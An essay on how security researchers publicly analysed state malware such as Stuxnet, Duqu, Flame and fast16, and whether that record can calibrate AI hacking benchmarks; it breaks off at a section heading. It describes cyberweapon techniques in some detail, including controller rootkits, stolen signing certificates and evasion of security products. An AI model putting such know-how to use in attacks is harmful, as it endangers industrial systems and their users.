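# Public forensic analysis of state malware by private security researchers, and its use in judging AI hacking

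## The tools, the analysts and the question

In public forensic analysis of state malware, security firms, university laboratories and independent experts study malicious software that governments built to spy or sabotage, and publish what they find. This work first drew worldwide attention with Stuxnet, a program that attacked the centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz.

VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010, according to *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). Sergey Ulasen, who led the team behind the company's scanning engine, described the discovery to Eugene Kaspersky, head of the Russian security firm Kaspersky, in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011). A customer in Iran had computers that crashed and restarted for no clear reason, and support staff passed the case to Ulasen. He suspected a faulty Windows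 set-up until he learned that freshly installed machines on the same network crashed too. He and his contact in Iran then got remote access to an infected computer and found the malware. It could break into fully updated Windows machines, and its drivers carried genuine digital certificates from respected companies, which are supposed to show that a file can be trusted. Ulasen tried to warn Microsoft and Realtek, whose certificate the attackers had stolen. He got no proper response, so he published the details on his company's website and an industry forum.

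A small company could do this to a secret weapon because malware has to run on the victim's machine. That leaves a working copy there, which the victim or the victim's antivirus company may find and pass on. Stuxnet also spread well beyond its target, which made copies easy to get. When rumours arose that it was aimed at industrial equipment, the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner and his team downloaded one. An early variant had been available since 2007, when, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), an unidentified person submitted it to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through many antivirus scanners. No antivirus company understood it at the time.

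### What the analysts work with

A sample is a copy of a malicious program that an analyst has obtained. Symantec, the American firm where Falliere and his co-authors worked, gathered 3,280 distinct samples of Stuxnet, which represented three variants. Researchers have found only one version of fast16, a sabotage tool from 2005.

Samples come as compiled instructions for a processor, without the programmers' source code. Reverse engineering means working out from those instructions what the program does. Symantec's *Fast16* examines the part of the malware that rewrites other programs as a computer reads them from disk, and uses it to identify two engineering packages, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, as the targets.

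Fast16 also illustrates the term "payload", which means the part of malware that carries out its purpose, as distinct from the parts that spread, hide or communicate. Fast16's payload falsified the results of calculations. Separate code copied the tool from machine to machine, and researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2026) inferred that the attackers wanted the same wrong answers across an entire facility.

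When the aim is spying, the tool is more often an implant, malware that stays on a machine to give its operator lasting access. Kaspersky (2015) describes a scientist who attended a conference in Houston in 2009 and later received a CD of photographs from the organisers. When he put it in his computer, hidden code on the disc infected the machine. Kaspersky named the attackers the Equation Group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Equation Group* notes that many people believe a state is behind the group, and they most often suspect the US National Security Agency (NSA).

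The disc from Houston relied on two zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. Falliere and colleagues count four unpatched Microsoft flaws in Stuxnet, but "zero-day" fits one of them only loosely, because a security magazine had printed details of that flaw in April 2009. Microsoft did not fix it until September 2010.

Stuxnet's payload targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that run machinery such as motors and valves. At Natanz, Siemens controllers operated valves on the centrifuges and read the pressure sensors. Stuxnet changed the code on such controllers and hid the change from anyone who inspected the code.

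Analysts also learn about computers they never examine through telemetry, the reports that security products send back from customers' machines. After the security firm ESET (2012) added detection of Gauss, a spying tool, to its products, most of the reports came from Lebanon, Israel and Palestine. The locations of infections can suggest whom the operators were interested in, but the reports cover only computers that run the firm's software.

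Evidence is easiest to fake when it concerns attribution, the judgement of who made or used a tool. Stuxnet contains a number that looks like a date, and one account tied it to the day Iran executed a Persian Jew for spying for Israel. In *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, Schneier (2010) objected that many things happened on that date. He added that Stuxnet's writers had been unusually careful about clues, so somebody might have planted this one to frame Israel, or Israel might have planted it to make it seem that someone was framing it.

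### The analysts

Ulasen conceded that VirusBlokAda lacked the people to analyse Stuxnet thoroughly, and better-equipped analysts, including Symantec's, soon took over. In July 2010 Symantec began to monitor traffic between infected machines and the servers that controlled them. By late September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The following year it set up a permanent investigation team. Symantec's *Meet the Threat Hunters Who Alert Security Teams To What's Coming* attributes this decision to the growing sophistication of attackers, and above all to Stuxnet. The same team later worked on Regin, a surveillance tool that Symantec described in *Regin* (2014).

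Kaspersky, based in Moscow, has been especially good at using one tool to find others. Its staff noted distinctive features in the modules of Flame, a large spying program, and searched for other code that shared them. The search turned up a program called Gauss in June 2012, as Kaspersky's *Gauss* recounts. The search also showed that an early version of Stuxnet contained a module borrowed from Flame's makers.

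The Laboratory of Cryptography and System Security (CrySyS) at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics relies on skill in cryptography and close reading, since it has no worldwide customer base to draw on. In 2011 one of its researchers, Boldizsár Bencsáth, was examining an unfamiliar attack and spent a weekend rereading the technical literature on Stuxnet. According to The Intercept (2014), he was surprised to find that the routines that concealed the code were nearly identical in both, down to a shared decryption key. The laboratory named the new tool Duqu and sent its report to the large antivirus companies. In *W32.Duqu*, Chien, OMurchu and Falliere agreed that the two were alike and concluded that Duqu was written by the same people as Stuxnet, or by people with access to Stuxnet's source code. In CrySyS's own journal article on the whole family, *The Cousins of Stuxnet*,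 Bencsáth, Pék, Buttyán and colleagues (2012) kept to technical matters and declined to speculate about who was responsible.

Langner knew factories, and he argued that nobody can understand an attack on physical machinery from code and zero-days alone, because the damage depends on how the plant works. He and his team spent three years matching Stuxnet's instructions to the equipment at Natanz.

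SentinelOne, a Californian firm founded in 2013, came late to this field. An NSA tool that leaked online in 2017 contained the name "fast16". SentinelOne's researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade followed up the name and found a sample two years later, but could not make sense of it for years. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that he and Vitaly Kamluk then turned to AI and published their findings in April 2026.

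The Chinese firm Antiy has published on Stuxnet and the Equation Group since the early years, and it ranks attackers by capability, which the others mostly avoid. Its top class, "A2PT", is for groups with large budgets and modular tools that run on every major platform. A SentinelOne researcher has complained that Antiy applies the label only to American operations, and Antiy answers that the criteria are technical. Antiy's report on fast16, *A "Psychological Warfare" to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, praises SentinelOne's analysis but attacks the motives for publishing it. The praise carries some weight because it comes from a political opponent, but it does not independently confirm the analysis of the code, since Antiy drew its own chart of fast16's behaviour from SentinelOne's report. Symantec's separate analysis of the malware comes much closer to independent confirmation.

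The table lists the main tools in the order the public learned of them. Operation Triangulation is the name of a campaign rather than a single program.

| Tool | Made public | What it was for | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 2010 | Sabotage of industrial machinery through its controllers | Falliere and colleagues |
| Duqu | 2011 | Espionage, with code very close to Stuxnet's | Chien and colleagues |
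| Flame | 2012 | Espionage; it could pose as part of the Windows update service | *The Cousins of Stuxnet* |
| Gauss | 2012 | Espionage; one encrypted module opens only on its intended target | *The Cousins of Stuxnet* |
| Regin | 2014 | Long-term surveillance | Symantec |
| Equation Group's tools | 2015 | A family of implants, with a module that reprograms hard drives | Kaspersky |
| Operation Triangulation | 2023 | Espionage on iPhones, including those of Kaspersky's own staff | Kaspersky |
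| fast16 | 2026 | Sabotage of research by falsifying computer simulations | Symantec |

### The question

Analysts did this work to protect customers and to find out what had happened, but it may now also help in judging AI hacking. An AI hacking benchmark is a set of tasks with a difficulty scale, which testers use to say which human attackers an AI system matches. The top of any such scale is elite state capability, which is what the best-resourced intelligence and military hacking units can do, including the intelligence, testing and access behind their code. Those units do not publish their methods, so whoever builds the benchmark must either rely on the outside analysts or obtain classified access, meaning permission to see secret government knowledge of hacking tools and operations. The question is whether the public record is good enough to build the benchmark without classified access.

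Characterising a capability can mean saying what the code does, who made it and for what purpose, or how hard it was to make and use. An analyst can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, so the answer depends on which is meant.

A benchmark needs to turn an account of what the code does into concrete tasks with outcomes that a tester can check. Reverse engineering is strongest here because the sample contains the instructions that ran on the victim's machine, but it can fail to show what those instructions were for. When Symantec released its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), its analysts had extracted all the controller code but still did not know what it controlled. They could see that the malware set an address to a number, but not whether that address controlled a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt, and they publicly asked for help from experts in industrial programming. A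 test that reproduced only the code would leave out the knowledge of the target that gave the code its purpose.

Benchmarks for AI hacking rely on attribution to label a task as the work of a well-funded state. This arguably requires less detail than a historian or a prosecutor would want, because the label doesn't necessarily depend on which state was responsible. In *Fast16 Malware*, Schneier (2026) calls the tool "almost certainly state-sponsored" but only "probably" American, and the label depends on the first, more confident judgement.

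A tester who bases an AI hacking task on state malware needs to get its purpose right, because the purpose determines what counts as success. In April 2026 SentinelOne had three candidate targets for fast16. SecurityWeek lists them as a Chinese structural design package, a program that models water systems, and LS-DYNA. Reports at the time raised the possibility of catastrophic damage to real equipment. A month later Symantec had confirmed that the malware tampered with simulations of explosives. The physicist David Albright told Zetter it was very unlikely that the false figures had reached real systems. He thought the aim was to waste the time of Iran's weapons engineers and lower their morale. A benchmark task based on the April reports could therefore have rewarded an AI for the wrong result.

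The difficulty scale has to come from estimates of effort, which are the least reliable part of the record. Symantec put Stuxnet's core team at five to ten people working for six months. That figure leaves out managers, quality testers and whoever built a replica of the target environment. The attackers also needed the plant's design documents and two stolen certificates. Fast16 has no headcount at all, only Vikram Thakur of Symantec telling Zetter that the expertise and human effort were "massive". Difficulty also falls once a tool is public. Langner argues that others could reuse Stuxnet's tactics without the resources of a state. If so, an AI system that repeats a published attack has done something easier than the people who invented it.

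The argument for relying on the open record is that it contains the tools themselves, which several teams with different interests have taken apart. The argument also rests on Langner's claim that forensic work can establish what the attackers meant to achieve and how. On this view, a benchmark needs a defensible ranking of tasks, not the full history of any agency.

The first objection to using these analyses to judge AI hacking is that outside researchers can study only the malware that somebody caught. Even after analyzing Regin, Symantec believed that many of its components remained undiscovered. Much of what makes a state a formidable attacker also happens away from the infected machine and may leave no trace in a malware sample. According to Zetter, for example, a Dutch mole secretly installed Stuxnet in Iran in 2007.

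## Getting hold of a sample, and how late it comes

Outside analysts have to wait until a copy of a state's malware turns up, and the way it turns up limits what they can learn. A lone file shows what the code can do, but to see how the operators used it, an analyst needs access to an infected network or one of the servers that controlled the malware.

### Broken machines and calls for help

Stuxnet was discovered because computers at an Iranian customer of VirusBlokAda kept crashing, and luck played a large part. Sergey Ulasen told Eugene Kaspersky that the partner in Iran who reported the fault was a friend who could message him directly. Ulasen and his friend began troubleshooting by telephone on a Saturday, while Ulasen was at a wedding reception 400 kilometres from Minsk, and found the malware only the following week.

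A call like this gives the analyst a complete infection on a working computer, but little about the victim. Iranian officials never responded to Ulasen's firm, and his friend asked not to be named in any report. Analysts later learned more about the victims because Stuxnet had spread widely. Each time it infects a computer, Stuxnet stores the date and some details of the machine inside itself, so every copy carries a history of the machines it has passed through. Security firms pooled their copies, as Mikko Hypponen (2011) recounts in *Stuxnet, Once Again*. Falliere and colleagues used these copies to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. They had few copies from the first wave in June 2009, so the reconstruction is weakest for the earliest attacks.

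Analysts got hold of Duqu through a victim, a Hungarian certificate authority (a company that issues digital certificates). The break-in there led to the malware's discovery, according to Kaspersky's *The Duqu 2.0 Technical Details* (2015). CrySyS passed a sample to Symantec on 14 October 2011. Chien and colleagues then confirmed infections in eight countries. In two cases they showed that the malware had arrived in a Word document attached to a targeted e-mail, but they could not determine how it got in in every case. Six days after Symantec received the sample, the attackers wiped the servers that relayed their traffic.

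Victims who come forward often want to stay anonymous. CrySyS Lab's *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012) warns that some of its references are deliberately wrong, to protect the people who supplied information and samples. As a result, other analysts can't verify where the code came from, though they can check what the laboratory wrote about it.

Researchers can also be asked to investigate malware without being given a sample. In April 2012, reports from Iran described a program, nicknamed Wiper, that was destroying data on company computers. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, asked Kaspersky to investigate. Kaspersky's *What was that Wiper thing?* describes the evidence, copies of several ruined hard disks. On some of them, the analysts found a deleted entry that pointed to a temporary file, but garbage data had overwritten the file itself. Wiper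 seems to have destroyed its own components before the victim's files. Kaspersky was sure that the tool had existed but never obtained a sample.

### Telemetry, archives and servers

Kaspersky was looking for Wiper but found Flame instead. Wiper's temporary files had names like those of Duqu's, so Kaspersky searched its telemetry for similar names. One of them appeared on an abnormally large number of machines. The file looked like rubbish, and the analysts noticed only by chance that it began the same way as a Duqu file. After they broke its weak encryption, they found what looked like records of captured network traffic, and other files from the same date led them to the rest of Flame.

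Telemetry gives an idea of how far a tool has spread and how many versions exist, but it reveals much less about the victims. In *The Flame*, Kaspersky could name the seven most affected countries, but it did not know how Flame first got into a network, and rules on personal data limited what it could learn about victims. Telemetry is also of little use until somebody knows what to look for. CrySyS Lab found that users of another security product had come across the file name of Flame's main component in Europe on 5 December 2007, but it had raised no alarm. F-Secure, the Finnish firm where Hypponen worked, had even held samples since 2010 and 2011. Its automated systems had collected them but never flagged them for a closer look, as he admitted in an article that Schneier (2012) quotes in *The Failure of Anti-Virus Companies to Catch Military Malware*. He added that researchers at other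 antivirus firms had found evidence that they received copies even earlier.

Researchers can get a sample from a shared archive such as VirusTotal without a victim coming forward. Somebody uploaded fast16 there in October 2017, six months after a group called the Shadow Brokers had published the stolen NSA tool that contains its name. Zetter suggests that the uploader may have belonged to that group. In her account, the search for fast16 began with the leaked name. SentinelOne's own report gives more weight to its researchers' search through old malware collections for early uses of Lua, a small scripting language that several advanced spying tools contain. That search turned up a file with the name "fast16" inside it.

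That file had been in the archive for years, and only one antivirus engine rated it as malicious, with limited confidence. SentinelOne had the code and its build dates but no infected machine, network traffic or control server, so it could not tell from the file whom the tool had hit or whether it had worked. A benchmark task based on a sample like this can test whether an AI system could write such a program, but not whether it could get the program into place, because the file contains almost no evidence of how that was done.

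Control servers can provide evidence that malware samples don't. Kaspersky and its partners obtained a copy of one of the servers that controlled Flame, and Kaspersky's *Full Analysis of Flame’s Command & Control servers* describes what was on it. The programmers had left nicknames and dates in their code, the earliest from 3 December 2006. A log that the operators had forgotten to delete from another server showed connections from 5,377 internet addresses in about a week. Of these, 3,702 were in Iran and 1,280 in Sudan, where Kaspersky had previously found few infections. The company raised its estimate of victims to more than 10,000.

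Researchers could not read the stolen documents because the server encrypted them so that only the attackers could decrypt them. The operators also collected and deleted the files every 30 minutes, and some survived only because the attackers had accidentally locked themselves out of the server. Server evidence can also disappear quickly. Kaspersky's *The Roof Is on Fire* (2012) reports that Flame's control network went offline a few hours after Kaspersky and CrySyS announced the malware on 28 May 2012.

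### Duqu 2.0: an attack on the analysts

Kaspersky detected the malware on its own network in early spring 2015, according to its report *Duqu is back* (2015). The company credited a test version of its own product against targeted attacks, a claim that also promoted the product. The intruders had been inside since some time in the second half of 2014, according to Goodin's *Stepson of Stuxnet Stalked Kaspersky for Months, Tapped Iran Nuke Talks* (2015). Kaspersky named the malware Duqu 2.0 because so much of its code matched the Duqu of 2011.

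The attack began with an employee in one of the firm's smaller Asia-Pacific offices. The intruders then gained administrator rights over the network and spread a small backdoor to other computers. When they wanted more from a computer, they added a much larger spying package. Both ran only in memory, so a restart removed them, but the attackers kept a way back in through servers with direct internet access.

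For once, analysts could watch a state operation from the victim's side, using their own logs and staff. Kaspersky counted more than 100 plug-in modules, against six known for the first Duqu. It could see how the operators moved between machines and which machines they chose for the full package. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of Duqu 2.0* concludes that the operators mainly wanted to spy on the firm's technologies and current research. The investigation also led to other victims, including venues for the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

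Even so, the analysts did not recover everything. When Kaspersky disconnected critical systems, the attackers realised it had noticed them and wiped the mailbox and browsing history of the machine where they had started, so Kaspersky could only suspect that they had got in by e-mail (Virus Bulletin, 2015). It also failed to recover one of the exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and inferred its use from events in the logs. The attackers had also changed file names and encryption methods from one attack to the next, so that finding the malware at one victim would be little help in locating others. This hinders the kind of telemetry search that had exposed Flame.

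Kaspersky thought that anyone who attacks a security company will almost surely be caught, and that the Duqu group had taken a huge risk in attacking it and failed. If so, analysts cannot count on getting many more samples from attacks on security companies.

### Seven discovery delays

Discovery delay is the time between a tool's first known build or use and its public description. The table lists this delay for seven tools, longest first. Start dates come from the malware or its servers. The third column shows the earliest date a copy is known to have been available to outside analysts, whether or not they recognised it.

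| Tool | First known build or use | First sample | First public description | Discovery delay | Dates mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | June 2005 | October 2017 | April 2026 | 20 years 10 months | SentinelOne, Zetter |
| Equation Group's tools | 2002 | March 2014 | February 2015 | 12 to 13 years | Kaspersky |
| Flame | December 2006 | Before 2010 | May 2012 | 5 years 5 months | Kaspersky, Schneier |
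| Stuxnet 0.5 | November 2007 | November 2007 | 2013 | just over 5 years | Symantec |
| Duqu | August 2007 | Autumn 2011 | October 2011 | 4 years 2 months | Kaspersky, Symantec |
| Stuxnet 1.x | June 2009 | June 2010 | June 2010 | just under 1 year | Falliere and colleagues |
| Duqu 2.0 | July 2014 | Early 2015 | June 2015 | 11 months | Kaspersky |

Kaspersky announced the Equation Group in February 2015 and had seen samples of its malware compiled in 2002. The date Kaspersky first obtained a sample is less certain, because it comes from a report posted on the hardware site TechPowerUp. According to that report, staff researching Regin examined a computer in the Middle East in March 2014 and found it infected with five advanced tools they could name and a sixth that nobody had seen before.

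Stuxnet 0.5, an early variant, had been on VirusTotal since 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues identified it, as they report in *Stuxnet 0.5*, after clues in the later versions pointed to an older one. The Duqu date rests on a single driver among samples that researchers in Sudan supplied, and a Kaspersky researcher told the trade magazine CIO that he could not be completely sure of the date.

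The median delay is a little over five years, but with only seven tools, it depends on which dates are used. The first recorded Duqu attack came in April 2011, and Kaspersky's firm evidence of Flame in circulation starts in early 2010. If the count begins at those dates, the median drops to two years and three months.

Estimated start dates for state malware are more likely to be too late than too early. In May 2012 Kaspersky believed the main Flame project began no earlier than 2010, but the server code then moved the date back to 2006. For Stuxnet, Zetter reports a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006, more than a year and a half before the first known copy appeared.

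Much of the delay also came after a copy was available. Fast16 was on VirusTotal for eight and a half years before anyone described it, and all of the measured delay for Stuxnet 0.5 came after it was uploaded. Samples are therefore scarce partly because researchers don't recognize the ones they could already obtain. Whatever the cause of the delay, a benchmark whose hardest tasks come from tools like these compares AI systems with state work that was typically several years old when the public first heard of it.

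### Why the true delays are longer

The table omits tools that nobody has found, and there is good evidence that such tools exist. Wiper is one. Flame's server code could handle three other malicious programs that were unknown at the time, and Kaspersky saw one of them still connecting from infected machines. McDonald and colleagues write that there are further versions of Stuxnet that nobody has recovered. In 2012 Hypponen thought it highly likely that attacks similar to Flame were already under way undetected. Firms also sometimes find a tool and choose not to publish, so the table omits those tools too.

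The table is also distorted because recent tools can appear in it only if someone caught them quickly. For example, suppose a state builds ten tools in 2006 and ten more in 2022. In each batch, two become public after 1 year, two after 3 years, two after 8, two after 15, and two never do.

At the end of 2026 an outside analyst counts the public tools. Eight of the first batch are public, with a median delay of 5.5 years. Only four of the second batch are public, the ones with delays of 1 and 3 years, so their median is 2. The analyst would conclude that detection had become much faster, although nothing had changed. The twelve public tools have a median delay of 3 years, while the true median for all twenty tools is 8.

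The real table is open to the same error. Duqu 2.0, its most recent tool, has the shortest delay. A tool from the same month in 2014 with a delay as long as fast16's would not become public until May 2035. Nobody can correct the median properly without knowing how many tools remain hidden, so the five-year figure is best treated as a rough lower bound.

### Loud tools and quiet ones

The tools that get caught are unlikely to be a fair sample of all such tools, because a program is more likely to be noticed if it infects many machines or breaks things. Stuxnet allows a comparison, since the same operation produced versions that were harder and easier to notice. McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 spread only through infected project files for Siemens control software and exploited no Microsoft flaws. It went unrecognised for more than five years. The later versions had many more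 ways to spread, reached computers far from Natanz, and went unrecognised for only a year.

The timing within that year fits too. The March 2010 version accounts for 69 per cent of the infections that Falliere and colleagues traced, and VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet three months after that version appeared. Version 0.5 also crashed its host on purpose, 20 days after installation, to force a restart, so crashes alone do not explain the difference. McDonald and colleagues read the more aggressive spreading as a sign that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its aim. If they are right, the attackers risked the spreading that exposed Stuxnet for that reason.

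Fast16 copied itself between computers on a local network by relying on weak passwords, and it did not install on any machine where it found one of 18 security products. The computers it infected were therefore the ones least likely to send telemetry about it. It stayed hidden for two decades, and if Zetter is right about who uploaded it, it surfaced only because the NSA had lost control of its files. An equally well-hidden tool from an agency whose files had not been stolen would probably still be missing from the table.

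Flame and Duqu show that how widely a tool spreads does not fully explain how soon it becomes public. Flame had perhaps 10,000 victims and still went more than five years without a public description. Kaspersky thought its unusual size had helped to hide it, because analysts expected malware to be small. Its operators also removed it from machines that did not interest them. Duqu had fewer than 50 victims by Kaspersky's estimate, yet it became public six months after its first recorded attack. One of those victims was a certificate authority, and Duqu 2.0 later attacked a security company. Victims like these have the skills to notice an intruder, or know whom to call. The public record therefore probably contains too few operations in which a state chose less watchful targets and made no mistakes, and those operations belong near the top of any difficulty scale.

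## Taking the code apart and finding its target: Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a good example of how outsiders can identify the physical target of a compiled file, because it spread so widely that analysts had thousands of copies to study. Symantec's malware analysts read most of the code within eleven weeks, but they needed help from a specialist in industrial networks to learn what it was for. Nuclear analysts in Washington and a control engineer in Germany supplied much of the remaining information about its purpose.

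### Unpacking the file and reading it

Symantec started work on Stuxnet on 13 July 2010. Most reports at the time dealt only with the Windows flaw that let the malware spread on USB sticks. In September, Falliere and colleagues recalled that people had soon taken it for a spying tool that stole designs for pipelines and power plants.

Stuxnet consists of a wrapper around one large library of code and two encrypted blocks of settings. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* goes through the library function by function, on the reasoning that this would reveal everything the worm could do. The list of functions also helps separate the payload from the rest of the code. Several functions copy the worm to USB sticks or across a local network. Others install it, remove it, check for an internet connection or collect updates, and separate drivers hide its files. One function instead replaces the component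 that Siemens's programming software, Step 7, uses to communicate with controllers.

Stuxnet uses this substitute to change a controller's code and hide the change, as Symantec reported on 6 August, 24 days after starting work. Analysts call software that hides an intruder's changes a rootkit, and O'Murchu's *An indepth look into Stuxnet* presented this one as the first ever for a PLC. The finding also undermined the theory that Stuxnet was built for spying, since stealing documents doesn't require changing a controller's code.

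Researchers identified the stolen certificates within days, because anyone can read the name on a driver's certificate. Verisign revoked Realtek's on 16 July. The next day ESET found a second driver, signed with a certificate from another company, JMicron, and Verisign revoked that certificate on 22 July. Finding all the Windows flaws took longer. VirusBlokAda had already reported the one that worked through USB sticks, and during August Symantec identified another in the Windows printing system and two more that give an intruder greater rights on a computer.

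Analysts also watched the worm run. From 20 July, Symantec monitored traffic from infected machines to the control servers. The traffic showed whether each machine had Step 7 installed, an early hint of what the attackers were looking for. On 22 August, Symantec noticed that it was no longer seeing new infections from Iran. It thought Iran had probably blocked the connections, so the worm may still have been spreading there. Ralph Langner's team ran Stuxnet in a laboratory with Siemens equipment. Langner said the team realised within hours that something was wrong in the exchange between the Windows software and the controller.

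A quick laboratory run would not have shown the sabotage. Before it acts, the code checks that the controller is connected to enough machines of the right make, then waits until it has recorded them running at certain speeds for about 12.8 days. Symantec calculated this wait from the code, which counts at most 60 readings a minute and acts only after about 1.1 million of them. The analysts also reconstructed the attack cycle from the code. The controller sends the machines abnormal speeds for either 15 or 50 minutes, lets normal operation resume, and waits about 27 days before the next attack.

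Symantec published the dossier on 30 September and revised it four times.

| Version | Date | Days since work began | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 September 2010 | 79 | How Stuxnet spreads, hides and infects controllers |
| 1.1 | 12 October 2010 | 91 | A Windows flaw that gives the worm greater rights |
| 1.2 | 3 November 2010 | 113 | How an infected controller behaves |
| 1.3 | 12 November 2010 | 122 | The type of machine under attack and the settings sent to it |
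| 1.4 | 11 February 2011 | 213 | The history of infections and the second payload |

The first version covered almost every component, but the researchers still could not identify the machinery that the controller operated. When they demonstrated the hijacking of a controller at a conference that autumn, they used balloons, joking that they could not afford a gas refinery. ESET's *Stuxnet Information and Resources* (2011) explains that the company kept revising its own long report, unlike most of its papers, as the attackers' purposes became clearer.

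### Twelve thousand infections, five organisations

In September 2010 Symantec still had too few copies of Stuxnet to learn much from the infection history stored in each one. ESET, F-Secure, Kaspersky, McAfee, Microsoft and Trend then contributed their copies. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* describes what Symantec learned from the larger collection.

Each copy of Stuxnet carried a list of the computers it had passed through and when. If the lists in two copies match for the first four entries and then differ, the copies had a common origin and passed through the same first four computers. By comparing all the copies it had, Symantec sorted the roughly 12,000 infections into ten trees, one for each initial infection at the five organisations.

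Symantec calls these organisations Domains A to E. The attackers hit Domain B three times, in June 2009, March 2010 and May 2010. At Domain E, three computers each started a separate tree of infections on the same day, two of them 17 seconds apart, and Symantec concluded that someone had put one infected USB stick into each computer in turn. The programmers compiled the 2009 version on 22 June, and it infected its first computer, at Domain A, about twelve hours later, so the attackers probably already had a way in.

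This analysis assumes that the records are accurate and reasonably complete. The times come from the infected computers' clocks, which may have been wrong, and the organisations' identities come from the network names those computers reported. The trees cover only about an eighth of the 100,000 infected machines that Symantec had counted by then. If the attackers had also started the worm at a sixth organisation, and nobody had collected any copies descended from that infection, the analysis would have missed it.

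A copy with an empty list must have come more or less directly from the attackers, so they probably chose these five organisations. Calling the organisations "targets" also implies that the attackers wanted to damage something there, which does not follow. Because Stuxnet spreads over local networks, Symantec assumed that the final target was close to the organisations where the worm started. The records do not show who carried it into the plant. Langner (2011) found the analysis plausible but could not verify it without access to the data. Readers of the dossier could not check it either, because Symantec left out the organisations' names.

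### From a number in the code to a centrifuge

To find Stuxnet's target, analysts had to work out which equipment would set off its payload. The press guessed at a target long before analysts identified one. Trend's *Iran neutralizes nuclear malware* (2011) mentions earlier reports in Western and Israeli media that linked Stuxnet to Bushehr, the site of Iran's first nuclear power plant. The guess had some basis, because Iranian officials had told the Associated Press that staff computers at the plant were infected, according to IT Pro's *Researchers make Stuxnet breakthrough*. But Stuxnet copied itself to ordinary Windows computers wherever it could, so those infections showed only where it had spread.

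The payload searches a controller's configuration for two identification numbers. A Dutch expert on Profibus, a network standard that connects controllers to machinery, answered Symantec's appeal for help and explained that every type of Profibus device has a registered number. These two belonged to frequency converters, power supplies that set the speed of a motor. Fararo Paya in Tehran made one type and Vacon in Finland the other. The payload goes ahead only if it finds at least 33 of these converters.

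It also requires the motors to run between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second), which rules out most industrial machinery. Symantec's *Stuxnet breakthrough*, published with version 1.3 of the dossier, points out that the United States restricts exports of efficient converters above 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium. But the analysts did not name a plant. They described themselves as "far from experts in industrial control systems" and asked readers what else might run at such speeds.

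The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that tracks nuclear programmes, took up the question within five days. In *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, Albright and Stricker (2010) first cautioned that high-speed converters also drive vacuum pumps in other industries, and that nobody knew whether Fararo Paya supplied Iran's enrichment programme. But the commands in the code suited the IR-1, the centrifuge Iran used at Natanz. The highest speed they set was near the limit for its aluminium rotor. Slowing the rotor to the lowest speed and then speeding it up again would take it twice through speeds at which it vibrates dangerously.

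*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reported a stronger match on 22 December. After slowing the motors, the code returns them to 1,064 hertz, which it lists as their normal speed. An official from a government that watched Iran's programme closely had given the institute the same figure for the IR-1 in mid-2008. A senior official close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit Natanz, put it at 1,065. Stuxnet was not publicly known in 2008, so the first official could not have chosen the figure to match the malware.

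The institute learned this figure in a private interview with an official. The analysts had no access to classified information, but they knew people who were well informed about Iran's centrifuges. A group without such contacts could have read the same code and not recognised the number.

The institute found no confirmation that Natanz used either make of converter, and even the IAEA did not know which converters were there. If the attackers were aiming at the plant, they had information that its inspectors lacked. *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010), a report for Congress dated 9 December, still described the actual target, "if any", as unknown.

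### Langner and the second payload

Stuxnet also contained code for a larger Siemens controller, the S7-417. Symantec had noticed this second payload but had not publicly described its purpose because it considered the code disabled. Langner took it apart and posted his findings as he went. On 15 November 2010 he reported that it feeds recorded sensor readings to the plant's own control program, so that everything looks normal during an attack. He published its timing on 8 December and linked it to centrifuges on 27 December. On 30 January 2011 he showed that its data fitted the layout of Iran's IR-1 machines.

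Version 1.4 of the dossier, published twelve days later, covered much of the same material as Langner's posts but did not mention him. Langner listed his dates beside Symantec's and called the omission "not good style, fellows". Symantec said only that it had documented the code because of renewed interest. The dossier's revision history supports Langner's claim to have published first, since it records no new material on this payload before version 1.4, but it can't show how much Symantec had already worked out privately. The agreement between the two is useful for judging the findings, but it was not a fully independent check because Symantec could read Langner's posts before it published.

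Langner was slightly unfair to write that Symantec had missed the match with Iran's centrifuges, because version 1.4 of Symantec's report suggests that the six groups of 164 devices in the code could be six cascades. A cascade is a set of centrifuges connected by pipes, and IAEA inspectors had reported that each cascade at Natanz contained 164 centrifuges.

The two also disagreed about what the number six meant. The S7-315, the smaller controller in the speed attack, communicates with up to six networks of 31 converters, and Symantec linked these with the six groups in the S7-417 code. Langner considered them unrelated. In his reading, each small controller runs the motors of a single cascade and needs several networks because one can't serve all the motors. The arithmetic supports his reading, since a cascade has 164 centrifuges and five networks of 31 would reach only 155. Each large controller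 handles the valves and pressure sensors of six whole cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

Symantec and Langner's most important disagreement was over whether the second payload had ever worked. Symantec found that the code never started because a function was missing. It also found unused sections and leftover test code, and concluded that the payload was unfinished. Langner thought it implausible that someone had disabled the code deliberately. He argued that the few errors he had found would not have stopped the attack, and that the unused sections could have come from ready-made programming tools. He suggested that the missing data might belong to the plant's own software. He did not claim that the code had run at Natanz: "we just say we don't know."

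### Stuxnet 0.5 settles part of the argument

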